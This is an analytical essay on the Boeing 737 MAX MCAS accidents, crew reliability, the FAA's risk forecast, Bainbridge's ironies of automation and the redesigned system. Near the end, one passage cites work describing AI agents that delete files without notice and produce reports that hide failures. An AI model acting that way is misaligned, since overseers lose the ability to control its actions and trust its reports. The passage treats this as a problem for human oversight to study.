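2. An ordinary operator is strong enough to use it for as long as necessary.
3. Using it does not take away another control that the operator still needs.
4. The automation does not re-engage by itself afterward.

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS, and holding the nose up that way eventually took more strength than the pilots had. The trim switches pass the first three tests but fail the fourth, because MCAS activated again after five seconds. The cutout switches kept MCAS off, but they fail the third test because they also disconnected the electric trim. The manual trim wheel worked when the aircraft was near trim and flying at moderate speed, but it failed the first two tests on Ethiopian 302.

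The best reply on Boeing's behalf is that pilots could combine two controls. Using the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim and then disconnecting the motor passed all four tests. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed did something close to this, so pilots did have practical authority over MCAS.

To override the nose-down trim, pilots had to correct the mistrim before disconnecting the trim motor, and it was easy to disconnect the motor too early. The Ethiopian crew used the correct switches but still could not trim the aircraft by hand. To find this weakness, an engineer would have to test the controls after a plausible but incomplete response. For example, a test crew could correct only part of the mistrim, disconnect the motor, let the aircraft accelerate, and then try the wheel.

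## How reliable crews would need to be

The Lion Air crew that landed safely on 28 October 2018 had the same controls, incomplete manual and false sensor reading as the crew that crashed the next morning. This suggests that the fault was survivable and that the outcome depended on the pilots, and American and French investigators partly agree. But one successful crew is poor evidence of how often pilots would succeed, which Boeing had to judge before it knew who they would be.

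### The flight that landed

The earlier crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. According to the NTSB, they also worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabilizer.

These pilots had never heard of MCAS, but they still found a procedure that stopped it while several misleading alerts were active. This shows that the fault did not doom every crew, and it is the best evidence that crew performance mattered.

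However, the flight was not a fair test of an ordinary crew, because an off-duty third pilot helped the two on duty. They also did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They used the switches only after several activations, and the captain then briefly turned the motor back on.

### The case against the crews

The NTSB and BEA objected when Ethiopia's final report blamed only MCAS. Aviation Week reported that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role than the design mistakes.

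BEA made the more detailed case, much of it about the two minutes before MCAS first activated. The stall procedure called for the autopilot to be off, but the captain tried three times to engage it. One of those attempts was at about 350 feet, although the airline's policy was to wait until 500. The autopilot engaged on the third attempt. The false sensor reading had raised the autopilot's minimum speed above the aircraft's maximum, so it lowered the nose to accelerate, and the aircraft descended at 1,400 feet per minute.

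The pilots barely discussed what was happening. When the captain asked what was going on, nobody answered. Neither pilot mentioned the messages about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, and BEA thinks they probably did not see the messages. The first officer had about 300 hours of total flight experience, and BEA believes he was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. BEA complained that Ethiopia had removed the parts of the cockpit transcript that showed his difficulties.

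BEA also faulted Ethiopian Airlines for distributing information about MCAS after the Lion Air crash only through Logipad, an electronic document system that gave the airline no way to check that pilots had read and understood the information.

Boeing made similar arguments in public. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, put part of the blame on pilots for not "completely" following procedures, according to press coverage that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican and also a pilot, made a more sympathetic version of the argument at a hearing that October (*The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). He said he did not blame the pilots. In his view, cheap air travel had spread worldwide faster than the supply of experienced pilots, and airlines had put people in cockpits before they were ready. He argued that pilots have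 to be able to fly the plane, and "not just fly the computer", when the technology fails.

Much of this is probably right, but the evidence about the Ethiopian crew also counts against the design. Inexperience, poor communication and a bulletin that pilots may not have absorbed are ordinary weaknesses, and a manufacturer that sells to airlines worldwide should expect them. If Graves was right about the shortage of experienced pilots, Boeing had even less reason to count on a skilled crew, since it was selling the MAX into the same boom.

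### Nine contributing factors

Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610 listed nine contributing factors. They included Boeing's incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond, the reliance on a single sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS, an AOA DISAGREE alert that did not work, the miscalibrated replacement vane and the previous crew's incomplete defect report. Another factor was that the accident crew did not manage the alerts and repeated MCAS activations effectively. The report attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses the pilots had already shown in training.

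Graves quoted an Indonesian investigator as saying that the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine contributing factors had been absent. Graves took this as a reason not to concentrate on the design. He compared accident prevention to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

The investigator's remark supports Graves's critics equally well. If every factor was necessary, either a better crew or a second sensor would have prevented the crash. The remark doesn't show which of these protections Boeing was entitled to rely on. In practice, a manufacturer can add a sensor check to every aircraft, whereas airlines have to train every pilot and keep that training current.

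The NTSB compared the three flights. Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed in its hazard classification.

The three crews' different responses are stronger evidence against the design than the two crashes alone would be. Training might have explained the same mistake by two crews, but three different responses make it more likely that the situation did not point clearly to one response. The NTSB also noted that experts generally believe aircraft should be designed to limit the consequences of any human error. The 2002 study by the FAA and industry had also called for designs that tolerate an incorrect response after a malfunction.

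### Pilots as "part of the system"

In November 2018, four weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one Boeing official rejected the claim that a single failure could defeat MCAS, saying that the trained pilot was part of the system. "Rightly or wrongly," he said, that was how Boeing had designed it. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft.

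The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later gave the committee much the same reason for keeping the MAX in service. When staff asked whether the single sensor, the missing risk assessment and the inoperative alert had struck him as serious warning signs, he said they had not, because the flight deck design relied on pilots to intervene.

Boeing counted pilots as a second layer of protection without estimating how often they would fail. Engineers make that estimate for other parts of a system, and it is reasonable to describe pilots as part of the system too.

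### Why both sides can be right

The claim that a better crew would have survived is about one flight, and it is true if some realistic change in what those pilots did would have saved the aircraft. The design was unacceptable if, across all the flights on which the fault might occur, too many of the crews who met it would fail.

Suppose 90% of crews would recover from some fault. After any crash, investigators could correctly say that most crews would have survived, and they could probably identify this crew's mistakes. But the fault would still cause a crash one time in ten. Finding crew errors after each crash therefore doesn't show that the design was acceptable.

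The effect of crew reliability on the crash rate is simple to calculate:

crash rate = how often the fault occurs × the share of crews who fail to recover

This example uses illustrative rates, not measured ones for the MAX. Suppose the fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the rules allow for a major failure, and 1 crew in 100 fails to recover. There would then be one crash per 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the limit of one per billion for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, no more than 1 crew in 10,000 could fail.

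The table extends the example to a fleet of 4,800 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year:

| Crews that fail to recover | Crash rate per flight hour | Compared with the catastrophic limit | Expected crashes in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times the limit | 14 a year |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times the limit | 1.4 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 times the limit | One every 7 years |
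| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | At the limit | One every 70 years |

In this example, there would be more than one crash a year even if crews handled the confusing emergency correctly 99 times out of 100, a success rate that would be very good in most jobs.

Engineers can also make the fault rarer. If it were a hundred times rarer, the aircraft would meet the limit even if 1 crew in 100 failed to handle it. This is usually the easier approach, because engineers can test a component for thousands of hours but can't test one pilot's response to a surprise thousands of times.

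The overall failure rate also depends heavily on the least prepared crews, which an average doesn't show. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 95 percent of crews fail 1 time in 1,000 and the other 5 percent fail 1 time in 5. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 90, and the weaker group accounts for more than 90 percent of the failures. Even if the stronger crews never failed, the overall rate would still be 1 in 100. A simulator test with capable, well-rested pilots would therefore miss most of the risk.

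The relevant failure rate is that of crews who face all the fault's other alerts at the same time, which may be much higher than the rate for a runaway stabilizer alone.

Pilot skill still matters, because pilots also deal with failures that no engineer foresaw. BEA's criticisms of the airline's training would be worth acting on even if MCAS had never existed. Pilots can become very reliable at handling emergencies that are easy to recognize and that they practice often, such as an engine failure on takeoff, but the MAX crews had not practiced responding to an MCAS failure.

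### What three flights can establish

One of the three crews recovered, but three attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent.

Three flights are more useful for testing a very optimistic assumption. If 99 percent of crews could recover, the chance that at least two out of three would fail would be about 3 in 10,000. But there are two reasons not to take this figure too literally.

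Investigators looked at these flights because two of them crashed, and successful recoveries attract much less attention. The first Lion Air crew's defect report did not mention the cutout switches, so their recovery might have gone unnoticed if the aircraft had not crashed the next day. Other crews could in principle have dealt with the fault and reported it as a minor problem, which would make the true success rate higher than the rate among these flights.

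The three crews also faced different conditions. Both Lion Air crews flew before Boeing and the FAA warned pilots about the fault, and the Ethiopian crew flew after. The only evidence of how well warned crews would do is therefore the Ethiopian flight, whose crew failed.

To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle an unfamiliar fault, researchers would need to test about 300 crews without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, they would need to test about 30,000. No manufacturer could run that many realistic surprise tests, so if a design needs crews to succeed 9,999 times out of 10,000, nobody can establish in advance that they will.

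### The FAA's forecast of December 2018

The FAA put a figure on crew reliability only after the first crash. On 3 December 2018, its staff used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate the danger of leaving MCAS unchanged. They assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted activation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

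The analysis predicted that even with the FAA's emergency directive of 7 November in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with MCAS unchanged would have 15.4 fatal crashes over its life, which the committee gives as 30 years. Those crashes would kill 2,921 people, including some on the ground. The Columbian reported that the FAA must issue at least a directive when a result on the same scale is above 0.02.

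The evidence for the 1 percent failure rate was thin. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said the FAA had expected 99 crews out of 100 to follow the directive and react within ten seconds amid the alarms, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*. In a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation cited in the committee's report, Michael Gillen concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full cognitive abilities after a startle. Pilots can act before then, but expecting 99 percent of crews to succeed within ten seconds seems very optimistic.

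The directive also gave little reason for confidence. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive required no training and gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not clearly identify an MCAS failure. In January 2019 Boeing proposed only Level A training, the lowest level, for the revised software it was preparing. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal but doubted that Level A was enough.

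### The decision to keep flying

The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and expected the revision by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

The regulator forecast 15 crashes and left the MAX in service, but the forecast covered decades and a much larger fleet. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, it comes to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet flew at most about 100 aircraft-years between the analysis and the second crash, so the forecast implied roughly a 1 percent chance of a crash in that time. The chance would be somewhat higher if the fleet took many years to reach full size.

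Those figures make the decision to wait a few months for a fix easier to understand, although even a 1 percent chance of losing an airliner to a known fault is a large risk to accept. But the figures depend almost entirely on the assumption about how often crews would fail. If the forecast scales directly with the failure rate, 1 failure in 10 would mean 154 crashes over the life of the fleet. If half the crews failed, the expected number of crashes before 10 March would be about 0.5, making a second crash about as likely as not. In December 2018 the FAA knew of one crew that had recovered and one that had not. It could reasonably hope that the directive would help more crews recover, but it had no measurements showing that 99 percent would.

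FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson, who took office after the analysis, told Congress that the agency did not consider any number of accidents acceptable. He also said the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time, but later acknowledged in written answers that it had known a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down. The agency declined to tell the committee which of its senior leaders had known about the forecast. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the forecast's details.

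### The National Academies' review

Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM, and an expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences published it in 2022. The Columbian reported that the FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel, so the review could examine only the general method. The review made 13 recommendations for improving that method.

The method could make a result based on rough judgment look precise. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, described an analysis of a different aircraft problem in which he had to estimate how often pilots would respond incorrectly. The FAA pilots he consulted gave widely varying answers. He settled on 1 in 100, based on their estimates and his 35 years of experience. A different choice could have changed the result significantly, but readers can't see that uncertainty in a forecast given to one decimal place, such as 15.4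 crashes.

The panel asked the FAA to provide guidance on how to account for uncertainty in such inputs and to try to measure how crews perform across the wide range of conditions in civil aviation. It also recommended independent peer review of analyses after significant incidents. The FAA had only one recognized expert in the method and no regular training in it, so few people inside the agency could challenge an estimate.

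## Bainbridge's ironies of automation and the 737 MAX

Forecasts of how often crews will fail usually treat their ability as fixed, but automation can change it. Pilots get little practice at flying by hand when automation does most of the flying, or at handling failures when their equipment seldom fails. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before the MAX flew. She argued that automating a process can leave its operators with a harder job than they had before. Her five-page paper was mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

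### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge began with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them from the system. She pointed out that designers' own errors are also a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators the tasks they could not automate. The resulting job can be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

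Two tasks usually remain, which are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires several things that automation tends to erode:

- **Manual skill.** An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner.
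- **Working knowledge.** People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She also worried that early automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.
- **A current picture of the process.** Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that preparation.

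The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong and the process may need unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator also has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

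Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. These systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so their operators get the least practice at intervening on the job.

### Bainbridge's remedies

The right remedy, in her view, depended largely on how much time a failure allows:

- If operators can stop the process simply and cheaply, it should shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot do this.
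- If a failure develops within a few seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the system.
- If there is slightly more time, operators can use responses that they have practiced until they are automatic. This takes frequent sessions in a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the system to cover every category of failure.
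- If there are several minutes, operators can work out what is happening and intervene by hand.

Bainbridge contrasted an aircraft with a nuclear reactor, her example of a system in which failures develop within seconds. A full MCAS command took just over nine seconds, and another could follow five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, so the MAX seems to belong with the systems that need thoroughly practiced responses. Pilots had a memory procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but they had not practiced it against the intermittent movements of MCAS.

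Bainbridge also wanted automation failures to be obvious, and suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If that wasn't possible, they could practice on simulators. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

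### Leftover tasks and missing training on the MAX

Boeing left pilots to deal with a false sensor reading, which closely fits Bainbridge's account of leftover tasks. But she describes tasks that designers cannot think how to automate, and engineers already knew how to automate this one. In December testimony titled *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, Endsley (2019) told the House on behalf of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society that the MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker compared two angle-of-attack sensors and activated only once instead of repeatedly. MAX pilots had to protect the aircraft from a failure that an existing version of the system was better designed to contain.

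Bainbridge described designers who automate because they distrust operators, a motive that fits the 737 MAX less well. Boeing relied on pilots to handle MCAS failures, and it did not add the system out of distrust for them.

The training irony fits the MAX best. Boeing omitted MCAS from the manuals partly because pilots would hardly ever encounter it. Bainbridge's argument implies that this rarity was a reason to train them, because they would never learn about the system from ordinary flying. Endsley cited a NASA study that found an 86% chance of a correct response in the "textbook" emergencies that pilots train for, but only a 7% chance in those they don't. Untrained emergencies are probably also harder, so training may not explain the whole gap, but it is large enough that it should worry any designer who relies on an untrained response.

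An airline cannot rehearse every rare failure, though. Bainbridge's general strategies are a partial answer, since one strategy may cover many faults and crews can practice it without knowing which sensor or computer will fail. A MAX crew, for example, might have practiced comparing the two sides' instruments whenever warnings conflicted, and trimming the aircraft fully before disconnecting the trim motor.

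### Hidden automation and over-trusted automation

Bainbridge's account of failing vigilance does not fit MCAS well. The software operated only when a pilot was flying by hand, and it activated within minutes of takeoff on both accident flights, so the pilots had not spent half an hour watching a display on which little happened. Boeing had also not asked pilots to monitor MCAS, and before the Lion Air crash it had not told them the software existed.

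In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet, near the end of a long flight from Taipei to San Francisco. The autopilot kept steering against the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its control, and the aircraft fell into a spiraling dive. The crew recovered and landed. Strauch (2017), who took part in the NTSB's investigation, used the case in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* to illustrate the vigilance problem, the difficulty of monitoring automation for hours. The autopilot had also disguised the effect of the uneven thrust by compensating for it, a danger that Bainbridge had described. MCAS, by contrast, created a disturbance in an aircraft that had been flying normally.

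The 747SP pilots relied too much on an autopilot they knew about. Hidden automation describes the MAX pilots' situation better than over-trust, because they had never heard of MCAS. Endsley wrote that pilots are most likely to be confused by automation when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction from them, when they have gaps in their knowledge of it, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. MCAS met all three conditions. In discussing computer assistance, Bainbridge similarly wrote that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

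This description fits Lion Air 610 better than Ethiopian 302. Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the fault before the Ethiopian flight, although the cockpit still had no display showing that MCAS was active.

The Ethiopian flight may also have involved some over-trust in a different system, the autothrottle. Endsley, who had only Ethiopia's preliminary report, thought the crew had probably lost track of their airspeed because they relied too much on the autothrottle. The later investigation showed that both pilots had remarked on the speed, so they had not simply forgotten about it. They may still have expected the autothrottle to reduce thrust, but its failure was partly hidden too.

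A 2013 crash combined both problems more clearly. An Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the edge of the runway at San Francisco after its pilots failed to notice that the autothrottle was no longer controlling their speed. According to Strauch, Boeing had not told its customers that the autothrottle could stop controlling speed in some circumstances, and the airline's instructors did not know. The pilots trusted the autothrottle too much, partly because nobody had explained its limits to them.

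Practice in monitoring may help pilots who over-trust a system, but pilots cannot monitor a system they do not know about. The manufacturer first has to describe the system to them and show them when it is operating.

### How well airline pilots keep their skills

How much an unused skill fades depends on the skill. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Pilots who had learned to scan instruments and handle the controls thoroughly could still do so well. The pilots had lost much more of their ability to remember procedures, track their position and recognize abnormal situations.

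Airline pilots still fly, but automation does much of their work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full-flight simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 hours of experience. They flew with different amounts of automation, including with none of the usual help with steering. Only two said they practiced without that help at least sometimes.

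The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with full automation and 15% without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

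The researchers then turned off the automatic failure warnings, without telling the pilots, and introduced three instrument faults:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | What happened | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
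| Unreliable airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% reached a stall warning | 94% |

The pilots rarely had difficulty noticing a problem. When the airspeed reading was unreliable, all 16 said that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stick shaker activated. Fourteen then lowered the nose, and only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

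Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also tended to have more stall warnings, a strong correlation (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who do not follow what the automation is doing lose the skills it replaces. But the correlation came from only 16 pilots, and an inattentive pilot might do badly on both measures for other reasons. The study also tested each pilot only once, so it shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined.

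*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, found more decline in hand-flying itself. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots, grouped by rank and by whether they flew short or long routes, flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large deviations, while Haslbeck and Hoermann compared average accuracy. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also reported weak hand-flying. When 30 airline pilots performed five basic instrument maneuvers without automation, their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's license.

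### Airspeed and hand trimming on the MAX

The unreliable-airspeed test is the most relevant of these results to the MAX, but the two situations are only loosely comparable. In the simulator, every airspeed reading was wrong and the stall warnings were genuine, whereas the MAX crews had correct readings on one side of the cockpit and a false stall warning. Their problem was easier in one respect, because comparing the two sides could have exposed the faulty one, but they had to work it out while the stabilizer kept moving. Experienced pilots in the test had trouble with conflicting information even without MCAS, so it is less surprising that the MAX crews struggled.

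The evidence on hand-flying is less relevant to the crashes. The 737 mostly flies shorter routes, so its pilots get more takeoffs and landings than the long-haul pilots who did worst. None of the three studies measured how well pilots turn a trim wheel.

Bainbridge's warning about the next generation fits hand trimming better than her warning about fading skill. Boeing had dropped the roller coaster technique from later manuals, so younger pilots had never learned it. Endsley made the same point about manual flying in general, warning that pilots who train mainly with automation may never develop the skills properly.

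A takeover also required physical strength, which practice could not have supplied. Endsley cited FAA research in which more than 60% of women, and between 15% and 65% of men depending on age, could not exert the short-term control forces that the rules allow a design to require. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to overpower a failure has to consider both their strength and how well they remember their training.

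### Earlier accidents

Endsley also told the House about a study listing 26 accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which, she said, pilots had serious trouble understanding or working with the automation. The report she cited, Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), presents the 26 events as examples, and some were not accidents. In 1988, for example, an Airbus A320 nearly landed three miles short of Gatwick. Twenty-four of the events date from before 1997, largely because many come from a 1996 FAA report. The list leaves out Air France 447, among others. It cannot show how common such accidents are or whether they are increasing, and it does not distinguish between faded skills and confusing design as causes.

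It does contain close precedents for the MAX. In three cases, all on Airbus aircraft, pilots pushed the nose down while the stabilizer trimmed it up:

- At Moscow in 1991, the autopilot of an Interflug A310 trimmed against the pilot. The aircraft pitched violently up and down several times before the crew regained control.
- At Nagoya in April 1994, a China Airlines A300 stalled and crashed after its autopilot did the same thing.
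- Near Paris that September, a Tarom A310 trimmed fully nose-up for unknown reasons. The elevators could not compensate, and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered.

In 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 crashed off the Dominican Republic after false airspeed readings set off an overspeed warning and then the stick shaker. Gawron writes that the contradictory warnings apparently confused the crew. Two decades before the MAX entered service, Boeing therefore had public evidence that pilots could fail to overcome the stabilizer with the elevator, and that false airspeed readings could produce contradictory warnings. These cases are better evidence about Boeing's assumptions than the total of 26.

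### Automation and the safety record

Flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated, which is the obvious objection to Bainbridge. *Prioritizing Mitigations in Flight Path Management Accidents* reports that the major accident rate fell by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2009, from 0.329 to 0.111 per million flight hours, and credits automation as one reason modern jets are safer. Strauch notes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in 1983. When he wrote in 2017, the country's last two fatal ones had been in 2009 and 2013.

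Automation does not deserve all the credit, since engines, procedures and oversight also improved. Some of the most useful additions were systems that warn pilots about mountains or other aircraft, which are close to the alarms that Bainbridge recommended. (Alarms have limits too. In Boeing's own data on crashes into terrain, which Endsley cited, crews responded late, wrongly or not at all to the ground-proximity warning in 26% of cases.)

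Bainbridge's argument is compatible with automation making flying much safer overall. If automation made emergencies in which the crew must take over 100 times rarer, but lack of practice made crews five times as likely to fail in them, crashes from those emergencies would still become 20 times rarer.

That argument works well for autopilots but poorly for MCAS. An autopilot takes over work in which pilots would otherwise make mistakes. MCAS adjusted the feel of the controls in conditions that airliners rarely meet, so it prevented little human error to offset the new failure it introduced.

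### Whether practice is enough

Another reply to Bainbridge is that airlines can maintain pilots' skills through regular practice. The evidence supports this for hand-flying, where recent practice made a clear difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul pilots fly shorter routes as well.

The evidence for training is less encouraging when failures are unfamiliar. In the 747 study, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for others. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the results do not support the idea that existing training solves the problem. Endsley also cited an experiment that recreated an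 automation-related accident, in which 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. When most pilots make the same mistake, changing the design will probably help more than further practice.

Pilots may not get the practice anyway. Asiana discouraged even occasional manual flying before its 2013 crash. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reported that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering their airline's flight-data monitoring. Most of those surveyed did not consider simulator training sufficient. Strauch counts flight-data analysis among the improvements that made aviation safer. If the survey is right, this monitoring also discourages pilots from maintaining the skills they need when automation fails.

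### Later reassessments

Strauch concluded that the ironies remained unresolved despite the fall in accidents, and he expected them to remain so as long as systems were imperfect and the public wanted a person available to step in. He also added others. Automation can hide a pilot's poor skills, as it did for the captain in a 1994 crash near Columbus, Ohio, who usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. Designers also keep adding functions faster than airlines can teach them, so a pilot can be fully qualified on an aircraft without understanding everything it may do. The MAX entered service the year Strauch published this, and its pilots soon became an extreme example of this second problem.

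*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to the specialists who study people at work. They tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. The Lion Air flight that landed safely illustrates this, since no procedure provided for the off-duty pilot in the spare seat who suggested cutting power to the trim motor.

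In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people approve one request after another, stop reading closely and gradually lose the skills they would need to catch a mistake. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and help people catch up on what an agent is doing, and they want employers to rotate overseers and preserve their expertise.

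This theory is mostly about automation that people trust too much, since the users know about the agent and may work with it every day. But Mitchell and colleagues also describe cases closer to the MAX, where agents delete files without notice or produce reports that hide failures. Rotation and practice would do little to help an overseer who cannot see that the agent has acted.

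## How the aircraft and its certification rules changed

Even with more practice and better manuals, the MAX would still have depended on pilots responding quickly and correctly to a failure. Boeing therefore also redesigned MCAS so that the aircraft handles most of what the original version left to the crew. The FAA added a requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how promptly pilots carry out an emergency procedure. Congress and regulators also tried to stop manufacturers from relying on untested assumptions about pilots, but that has taken much longer.

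### The revised MCAS

MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack vanes, according to the FAA. Once the flaps are up, each flight control computer compares the two readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer switches off MCAS and the speed trim system for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because the readings from two working vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage can differ somewhat in flight. The readings were 21 degrees apart on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59 degrees apart on Ethiopian 302, so the comparison would have detected both faults.

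If the readings are closer than that, the computer uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. For example, if the vanes read 4 and 9 degrees and the previous result was 5, MCAS uses 5. This limits the effect of a vane whose reading swings up and down.

MCAS can still run on a single vane, but only if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other sensor and discards its reading. The remaining vane would then have to fail on the same flight to activate MCAS wrongly, which the FAA considers extremely improbable. Even then, MCAS could issue only one command.

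Boeing also stopped the repeated commands. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and cannot activate again until the angle has dropped well below that threshold. Pressing the trim switches pauses MCAS but no longer resets it. If a pilot restores only 1.5 degrees after a 2.5-degree command, the aircraft now stays 1 degree out of trim, because no second command adds to the error.

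For MCAS to activate, the angle of attack must also rise from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up. On both accident flights, the false reading was already high when the crew retracted the flaps, so this condition alone would probably have kept MCAS from activating.

The last major change limits the stabilizer's total movement. The software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates. If the stabilizer moves so far from that position that the pilots might not have enough elevator control to counter it, the software disables MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. Pilots should therefore always be able to hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. A single MCAS command can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, and the FAA does not expect the aircraft ever to reach the overall limit.

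### Changes to the computers, wiring and alerts

While reviewing the new safety analysis, Boeing and the FAA found another way for the stabilizer to run away. A very rare fault inside a flight control computer could send it false trim commands, and the pilots would have had to step in promptly. This fault would probably have passed the original assessment as a runaway stabilizer that crews knew how to stop. This time Boeing added a monitor. Each computer calculates what the stabilizer should be doing and compares the result with the other computer's commands. If they disagree for a total of one second, the monitor blocks the faulty commands. At MCAS's trim rate, the stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree in one second, compared with just over one degree in the four seconds that Boeing had once allowed for a pilot to respond.

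The monitor needs both computers, so airlines may no longer fly passengers with either one out of service. Boeing also rerouted stabilizer wiring in 12 places because the original layout did not meet a 2007 rule on separating wires.

The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every MAX, whether or not the airline bought the optional display. When the computer shuts off MCAS because the vanes disagree, a caution light directs the pilots to a SPEED TRIM FAIL light, which requires no action from them.

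| What has to happen after a failure | Original MAX | Revised MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize that an angle-of-attack reading is false before MCAS acts on it | Nobody; pilots had to notice the effects | The computers compare both vanes |
| Prevent repeated nose-down commands | Pilots use the cutout switches | The software allows one command per event |
| Keep enough elevator to hold the nose up | Pilots trim fully after each command | The software limits the total movement |
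| Stop false trim commands from a faulty computer | Pilots | The other computer |
| Fly with a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds | Pilots | Pilots, with revised checklists and training |

### What still depends on the crew

A false angle-of-attack reading still sets off the stick shaker and corrupts the airspeed and altitude displays on one side. The crew has to work out which instruments to believe and fly the aircraft by hand. The FAA argues that a properly trained crew can manage this, because on the accident flights the moving stabilizer created by far the most workload and was the only problem that prevented a safe landing.

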